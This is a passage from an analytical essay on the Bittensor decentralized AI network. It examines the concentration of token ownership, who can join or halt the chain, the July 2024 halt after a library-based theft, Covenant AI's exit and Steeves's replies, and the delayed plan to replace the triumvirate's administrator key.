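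OpenAI's Dean Ball has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", where AI is a public good instead of a market product. Bedor quotes the remark but finds the prospect of freely available AI rather appealing. Bittensor's advocates would reject the label. Steeves calls Bitcoin mining "capitalism in its purest form", and the investor Mark Jeffrey, in an episode of This Week in Startups (2026), called Bittensor the "most ferocious form of capitalism" he had ever seen. *The Bittensor Standard*, on Bittensor's site, compares capital markets to the way slime mold distributes resources.

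The Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) uses the word "commons" for the shared body of code and research that every current model depends on. The word does not appear in Steeves's essay or the Charter.

A commons has rules as well as shared access. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, and found that the lasting ones had clear membership, monitoring, and rules that most of the people affected could help to change. At least one large AI project has worked in a similar way. In 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand researchers in BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built a language model called BLOOM. Working groups decided on the data, an ethical charter and a license that forbids certain uses. Nobody could buy extra votes, though Hugging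 Face surely had more influence than a lone volunteer.

On Bittensor, a subnet's owner writes its rules, stake determines how much a validator's scores count, and the token market steers rewards among subnets. Steeves compares this to a version of Google in which every team has its own tradable token and must keep persuading speculators to fund it. People who dislike a subnet can sell their tokens and move to another. That freedom is useful, and leaving a commons may be harder, but being able to leave is different from helping to make the rules.

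Bittensor has a good technical reason to weight votes by wealth. It lets people take part anonymously, so under a rule of one vote per account, anyone could win by opening thousands of accounts. Weighting votes by stake prevents this because splitting a stake across accounts doesn't increase it. A community that wants equal votes has to establish who its members are, which means admitting some people and refusing others. BigScience's members governed themselves but needed a public supercomputer in France to train BLOOM. Bittensor's market at least offers a way to raise computing power without relying on a government.

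Bittensor's public code is a commons in the Open Source Initiative's sense, with a market for paid work on top of it. It isn't obvious in advance who will benefit from this arrangement. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that open source set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Similarly, token investors could gain the most from Bittensor, even though it is meant for everybody.

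### How widely people own Bittensor

Steeves writes that Bittensor will ensure that intelligence "is owned by everyone". The best test of that claim so far is Lui and Sun's study, which uses 6.66 million records of 121,567 wallets from before the redesign of February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held a median of about 90% of the stake in a subnet, and they held less than half in only three of the 64 subnets. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority.

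Percentages of wallets can mislead, however. Lui and Sun count between 10,000 and 20,000 wallets in some subnets, but Maymin says a subnet can have at most 256 participants at a time, so the totals must include many people who had left. Lui and Sun's single-day snapshots are more informative. In these, a majority typically required about 1% to 2% of wallets, which would be three to five in a full subnet of 256.

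They also calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each holder's share of the total. With n equal holders the index is 1/n, so its reciprocal gives a rough equivalent number of equal-sized holders. The median subnet scored 0.06 for validators, equivalent to about 17 equal validators. Lui and Sun cite an American antitrust threshold that counts anything below 0.15 as unconcentrated. Seventeen suppliers would be healthy competition in most industries, but that would not amount to ownership by everyone.

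These figures are probably a better measure of voting power than of wealth, because thousands of small owners may have staked their tokens with one large validator. The owners keep their tokens and can move them, but the validator does the scoring while the tokens are staked with it.

Lui and Sun's claim that stake drives rewards is clearly right for validators but doubtful for miners. Among validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was between 0.80 and 0.95, and the payment formula includes their stake. According to the formula in Lui and Sun's appendix, a miner's pay depends on the scores the miner receives and the stake of the validators who gave them, not on the miner's own stake. Successful miners may have kept their earnings staked, in which case the rewards caused the stake. Miners' pay was also much more evenly spread. In the median subnet, the Gini coefficient for rewards,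 where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one party has everything, was 0.50 among miners and 0.98 among validators.

Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets, which somewhat supports the hope that ownership spreads with time. Lui and Sun propose to speed this up by capping each wallet's counted stake at the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their simulation, it then took about 20% of wallets to form a majority. But a rich holder could divide their stake among many wallets, each below the cap, and anonymity would make this hard to detect.

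### Steeves's answer, and newer figures

In his June 2026 essay, Steeves argued that TAO ownership is more evenly spread than on most major blockchains, and that no account holds a fortune like Satoshi Nakamoto's. TAO Daily's summary gives no figures for the comparison. The exchange Binance holds the largest balance, more than 778,000 TAO, which is over 7% of the 10.5 million issued by the first halving. But Steeves points out that these tokens belong to Binance's customers (TAO Daily, *Const Sets the Records Straight on $TAO’s No-Premine, Work-Based Economy*).

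Steeves also stresses that there was no "premine", meaning that the founders didn't create coins for themselves or investors before the launch. But they mined early, and between 2021 and 2023 they sold about 600,000 TAO to the investment firms Firstmark, Digital Currency Group and Polychain at an average of $18. The price in March 2026 was about $345. Few people had heard of the network when coins were easiest to get, even if everyone faced the same rules. At 1 TAO every 12 seconds, the network would have issued about 5.1 million between the start of 2024 and the halving, which implies that just over half of the coins in existence at the halving dated from before 2024.

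Fortune (2024) reported that Polychain helped set up Bittensor in 2019 and held around $200 million of TAO by April 2024. According to TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust*, Grayscale warns investors in its filing for a Bittensor fund about concentration tied to Digital Currency Group. This doesn't disprove Steeves's comparison with other blockchains, where early insiders often did better, but "everyone" overstates how widely ownership is spread.

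The newer figures for subnet tokens are mixed. Gaspar found in May 2026 that the top 20 to 50 holders had most of the circulating supply in many subnets, and that only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders in a week. By contrast, TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* reports that it would take 64 holders to make up a majority in the subnet Bitcast. Bitcast is the standout in that article, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence about the typical subnet. According to macrozack, Steeves discussed in his university talks how markets tend to concentrate wealth and how a network's design can strengthen or weaken that tendency.

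Anyone with a little money can buy TAO, whereas the private funding rounds he complains about are closed to most people. This difference would matter less if OpenAI and Anthropic completed their plans to sell shares to the public. Ordinary people could then own part of either company, with about as little influence over it as a small TAO holder has over Bittensor.

### Allies and rivals in 2026

Bittensor has some powerful allies in defending open weights. In July, according to Willison, almost every big name in American AI signed public letters supporting them. In August the Open Source Initiative told its members that the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders against open models. Such restrictions would also hurt Bittensor, because its miners can run downloaded models and its trainers publish the models they train.

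The alliance covers only access. Moonshot, France's Mistral and other open-weight developers are conventional companies that choose what to release. In his August essay, Mark Zuckerberg shares Steeves's hope that powerful AI will reach everybody, but he holds a majority of the votes at Meta and hasn't offered to give them up. For Steeves, that leaves the main problem unsolved, though it may not matter much to a user who just wants a good model that nobody can switch off.

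Other crypto projects are closer to Bittensor and compete with it for investors and talent:

- **NEAR** puts privacy first. Since 12 August, Own Your Mind reports, each confidential request to its AI service has come with a certificate, signed by Intel, that the prompt stayed encrypted inside a sealed chip. Users no longer have to take NEAR's word for it, but they do have to trust Intel.
- **Sentient** wants developers to release weights and still earn money from them, by hiding "fingerprints" in a model that reveal unlicensed use. This addresses the conflict between open weights and valuable ownership directly. A model that people need permission to use wouldn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, though.
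- **Nous Research** also trains open models over the internet. It once ran a subnet on Bittensor, then left and raised money at a token valuation of $1 billion, according to Gaspar, who sees a risk that successful teams will use Bittensor's rewards to get started and then go.
- **Prime Intellect**, which made INTELLECT-1, shares the aim of open models from scattered computers. It raised $130 million from investors at a $1 billion valuation to build an "open superintelligence stack", as TBPN's *Ben Thompson Joins, 5.6 Sol Reactions, Coatue Bets Big on Blue Origin* (2026) notes. That is the startup financing that Steeves expected open ownership to replace.

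Some advocates outside crypto also use the language of ownership, but without a token. O'Reilly Media's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026) is a conversation about open source AI with Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Owning a model in this sense is like owning a tool, because anyone who has it can use and alter it without asking permission. This kind of ownership brings no share in future profits and no influence over the next model, but it doesn't depend on a token's price, and people who arrive late get the same thing as those who came first.

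## Permissionless and censorship-resistant: who can join and who can stop it

A permissionless network lets anyone who meets its technical and financial conditions take part without needing approval. A censorship-resistant network makes it hard for any company, state or insider to block a participant, a transaction or a service. A network can have either property without the other. A few people may be able to halt a network that anyone can join, and a members-only network with computers in thirty countries could be very hard to shut down.

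Censorship resistance also depends on who is trying to censor. Keeping copies of a ledger on many computers helps against a government that seizes some of them, but not against people who can change the rules on all of them. A government that can't reach every computer can still put pressure on those people, so a ledger that insiders can easily censor is usually easy for outsiders to censor too. Steeves accepted much of this in February 2026. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, he said on the community call where he announced his resignation that Bittensor couldn't claim to be unstoppable or permissionless while a small group controlled the chain.

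People also use "uncensored" to describe a model that refuses no request. A company can run such a model on one server that a court could switch off, while a network that nobody can shut down can still offer models that won't help build a bomb. The Charter's signatories seem to want the second arrangement, since they oppose harmful content but promise to spread control over what counts as harmful. On Bittensor, each subnet's owner and validators would presumably set its standards, and a user refused by one subnet could try another. Nobody could then guarantee that the network carries nothing harmful, unless someone kept the power to cut off a subnet.

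### Joining as a miner, an owner or a validator

Bittensor is much more open about who may do the work than about who may run the blockchain underneath.

| Layer | Who can take part | Who can refuse or stop a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Anyone who pays the subnet's entry fee | The subnet's owner, through fees and scoring rules; validators with half the stake |
| Opening a subnet | Anyone who pays the registration price | Holders of the administrator key, who can cut off its rewards; a newcomer, if its token price is the lowest |
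| Scoring work | Anyone with enough stake | Validators with half the stake, who can override the rest |
| Producing blocks | Approved computers only | The other approved computers; holders of the administrator key |
| Changing the software | Two of the triumvirate's three members | Any two members who withhold approval |

A miner's entry fee rises by 26% with each newcomer and halves about every 72 minutes, so three quick arrivals double it. Bittensor's *Running a subnet*, a guide for owners, gives default limits of 0.0005 and 100 TAO, or about 16 cents and $31,000 at June 2026 prices. New miners can't lose their places for about the first 14 hours. Owners can change the fee limits, or offer entry in exchange for solving a computing puzzle. They can also shrink a subnet from 256 places to as few as 64, at most once a month, which removes the lowest earners. The guide lists no command for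 expelling a particular miner. To do that, an owner would need scoring rules that the miner couldn't satisfy and validators willing to apply them.

No committee reviews a new subnet, but opening one is expensive. The price doubles with each registration, then falls over about two weeks to a default minimum of 1,000 TAO. In June, the price jumped from 230 to 1,500 TAO, or about $470,000, according to *Bittensor's Subnet Registration Costs Soar to $470,000* (Miller, 2026), so the minimum was evidently lower then. The payment goes into the pool that backs the subnet's token, and the owner recovers it only if the subnet earns enough. Several people can raise the money together. Once all 128 places are full, a new subnet replaces the one whose token has the lowest average price, excluding subnets less than about six months old.

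A new subnet has no validators, however, and its owner needs as much stake as anyone else to score miners. An owner who is short of stake usually asks an established validator to support the subnet with its own. That validator can refuse, so in practice the owner needs somebody's permission.

Validators have also policed subnet owners. Bittensor's roadmap from early 2026 describes owners who secretly mined their own subnets or tried to launch Ponzi schemes. Validators responded by setting scores that destroyed those subnets' rewards instead of paying them to miners. Doing this requires half the stake but no special key. It is a reasonable defense against fraud, but honest miners on the same subnet also lose their pay, and validators could do the same to a subnet they merely disliked.

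### Producing blocks and changing the software

Bittensor's blockchain uses "proof of authority", so only approved computers can add blocks to the ledger. These authorities take turns, and a block becomes final once authorities with more than two-thirds of the voting weight accept it, according to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*. Anyone can run a computer that checks the results, but neither doing so nor owning TAO makes someone an authority. A single authority can only delay a transaction, because the next one may include it. The authorities could block a transaction permanently if they acted together, and those with a third of the voting weight could stop the chain from finalizing any new blocks.

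In December 2025 the network began encrypting transactions until they enter a block, so that traders can't profit from seeing them early. This offers little protection against censorship, because the computer producing the block holds the key. According to the roadmap, Bittensor needs a version without this weakness, among other things, before it can let stakeholders choose the block producers.

Changes to the blockchain's rules go through an administrator key, which developers call "sudo". An automated system builds each new version, tests it on two practice networks and proposes it for the main one. Two of the triumvirate's three members must then approve it, according to Bittensor's *Release process*. Anyone can rebuild the software and confirm that it matches what the members signed. This guards against hidden changes, but outsiders have no way to reject a change made openly. The administrator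 key can also replace the authorities, so two signatures are enough to control both the rules and the choice of authorities. Two people can therefore replace the blockchain's code, although the Charter describes openness and decentralization as "immutably written into its code".

Bittensor's older documentation describes an earlier design in which a proposal also needed a majority in a senate of leading validators. The senate may not have been a strong check, since TAO Daily's *Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?* reports the view that it was less effective than it should be. Developers have since removed the senate from the software without replacing it, so the triumvirate now faces fewer formal limits.

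### The halt of July 2024

The foundation showed on 2 July 2024 that it could stop the chain. A thief began emptying Bittensor users' wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers twenty minutes later. At 7:41 it put the chain's validators, the computers that produce blocks, behind a firewall in "safe mode". No other computer could connect, and transactions stopped. *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (The Block, 2024) reports this timeline from the foundation's own post-mortem.

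A thief took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), someone had used leaked credentials to publish a counterfeit version of Bittensor's software library, which copied users' private keys. The blockchain itself had no flaw. Manifold and another team trapped some of the money and stopped the thief from using a bridge to move more of it.

By the morning of 4 July, the chain had gone about 35 hours without a transaction. The foundation was still working on 5 July to restore normal operation, according to ChainCatcher's *A mechanism is being established to ensure the safety of funds* (2024), so the interruption lasted at least two days.

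Halting the chain probably protected some people's savings, and a bank would have done much the same. But one organization, acting within 35 minutes of the first theft, also stopped payments by everyone uninvolved in it. A court order to that organization could presumably have had the same effect. Bittensor has since begun requiring each file of the library to carry proof that it came from the official release system. This addresses the method the thief used, but a small group of approved computers still produces the blocks.

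### Covenant AI's exit

On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that his company was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". He accused Steeves of controlling the triumvirate and deploying changes whenever he liked, "without process and without consensus" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Dare also listed four actions that he considered punishment for Covenant AI's growing independence. Steeves answered each on X the next day, according to The Block.

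| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no ability to suspend rewards. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running and were burning nearly all their miners' rewards. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels. | Dare had retired the channels himself. Steeves temporarily stopped him from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", later restored the ability, and never removed his moderator role. |
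| He unilaterally retired the team's subnet infrastructure. | "Not even sure what this one means." |
| He used large, visible token sales as economic pressure. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He can't avoid being visible, and he has the right to trade. |

The first and last allegations overlap. Under the net-flow formula then in force, Steeves, like any large holder, could reduce a subnet's rewards by selling its tokens, without any privileged key. Sales as small as he described would have had little direct effect, but other investors may well have followed the co-founder's lead.

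Holders of the administrator key can now switch off a subnet's share of new TAO, and the subnet's owner can't switch it back on. It isn't clear whether this switch existed in April. Using it would have required the triumvirate's authority, so Steeves's denial is convincing only if he didn't control the triumvirate. He didn't respond to Dare's claim that he controlled it, or to the charge that the network's governance is a facade.

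On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it presented as internal documents and blockchain records from whistleblowers. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had come from infrastructure controlled by Steeves, and that the other two keyholders had signed within minutes. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the count. The blockchain should record which keys signed and when, but linking a key or a server to Steeves requires other evidence.

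Even if the count is right, lead developers normally propose most changes to their software. The speed of the other signatures would be more worrying, because three keyholders protect the network only if they review what they sign. They may have reviewed the changes privately beforehand, but then token holders had no way to know.

Other subnet teams stayed, including Chutes, which runs open models for customers and was then the largest subnet. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, its representative, Durbin, describes Chutes as a group of independent corporations with no chief executive, whose members draw pay from funds locked in a smart contract. He offered to help other teams copy the arrangement. The arrangement could protect a team's savings from a hostile founder, but it could not protect the team's future rewards from whoever holds the administrator key.

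### Steeves's defense

In his June essay, Steeves conceded much of what he had left unanswered in April. He acknowledged that he still set the network's direction and that it was not yet decentralized in the way Bitcoin is. According to TAO Daily's summary, he sees decentralization as a set of layers and thinks Bittensor began with the ones that are hard to add later. He counts among these the lack of a premine, the spread of ownership, independent subnet and validator teams, and the ability to mine or open a subnet without showing identification. He thinks giving up control of the direction too early would lock in mediocrity.

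He is right that the order matters. A project that starts by reserving coins for insiders or vetting its users will find either hard to undo. His claim about entry also largely holds for miners and subnet owners, if they have enough money. But control of the software matters more than the other layers, because whoever has it can rewrite them. Miners can join Bittensor without permission only as long as two keyholders leave the entry rules unchanged.

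The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker than it sounds. Satoshi Nakamoto dominated Bitcoin's early development and probably mined a large share of the first coins. But anyone could produce Bitcoin's blocks from the beginning, and users' computers followed a rule change only after the users installed it. Bittensor approves its block producers, and an upgrade with two signatures takes effect on the chain itself. Nakamoto also stepped back after two and a half years, while Bittensor would be more than six years old at the end of Steeves's eighteen months.

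The crypto news site BSCN (2026) reports a nearly opposite comparison from the same essay, in which Bitcoin had to be decentralized from day one to resist financial control, while AI hasn't yet faced the same regulatory pressure, so Bittensor can wait. This is closer to Bitcoin's history, but the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models that same month, so if government pressure is the reason to decentralize, AI already faces it.

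### The plan to replace the administrator key

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated on 3 August, sets out what should replace the present arrangement:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to respond. Half the seats go to leading subnet owners and half to the largest eligible stakeholders. If 75% approve, the change takes effect at once, and if 51% object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

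The reviewers would be the first people outside the triumvirate since the senate disappeared to have formal power to block a change. Silence counts as consent, so if all 32 places were filled by different people, 17 of them would have to object within two days to stop it.

The early 2026 plan would have given each group more power than the August version. A simple majority of either group, or nine of its 16 members, could have canceled a change, although the counting method was still under discussion. Each group could also have replaced one member of the triumvirate every six months. Under the August version, all 16 subnet owners would lose if they objected without any stakeholders, and the triumvirate would have to approve any change to its own membership.

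The dates have slipped as well. In February Steeves promised to decentralize the chain's computers within six months and its governance before the end of 2026. In May The TAO Daily reported that he expected the governance change "this summer". A June draft of Bittensor's documentation described the system as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but according to the August page, it wasn't. The official upgrade log lists neither reform among the releases through October or the upcoming ones, and in November upgrades still needed the triumvirate's signatures. The chain also still uses proof of authority, which is expected to be replaced "within roughly the next year", according to the documentation, though no date is set. As of early December 2026, neither reform appears to have reached the main network.

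Delays matter more than usual here because Steeves defends his control as temporary. His own target for the handover, around December 2027, is still a year away. Delays are common in software, though, and a careless handover could be worse than a late one.

### Who counts as extractive

Steeves's list of work to finish before he gives up control includes the "active exclusion of extractive teams", meaning those that take money out of the network and add nothing. In the same essay, he describes some critics of his updates as bad actors who use decentralization as a shield, and says he doesn't intend to listen to them. In February he had said that scams come with a permissionless market, but he also accused Subnet 104 of manipulating its incentives and suggested that one of the first uses of the new governance could be a vote to stop such a subnet's rewards.

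A subnet that receives no new TAO can still trade its token and score its miners, so excluding a team from rewards isn't quite the same as expelling it. Permissionless entry also needn't include a right to a subsidy. But outside customers pay for only a small part of the work on Bittensor, so most teams probably couldn't survive without new TAO.

Reasonable people will also disagree about which teams are extractive. One reason Steeves gave for selling Covenant AI's tokens was that it was burning nearly all miner rewards, but about half the network's subnets were doing the same that month. A vote would be fairer than his judgement alone, but the voters would include subnet owners who compete with the accused team for the same pool of TAO. A fixed rule, such as the filter that reduces rewards for subnets with low token prices, is more compatible with a permissionless network. The filter can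 penalise a good team with an unpopular token, but the team doesn't need anyone's approval to be paid.
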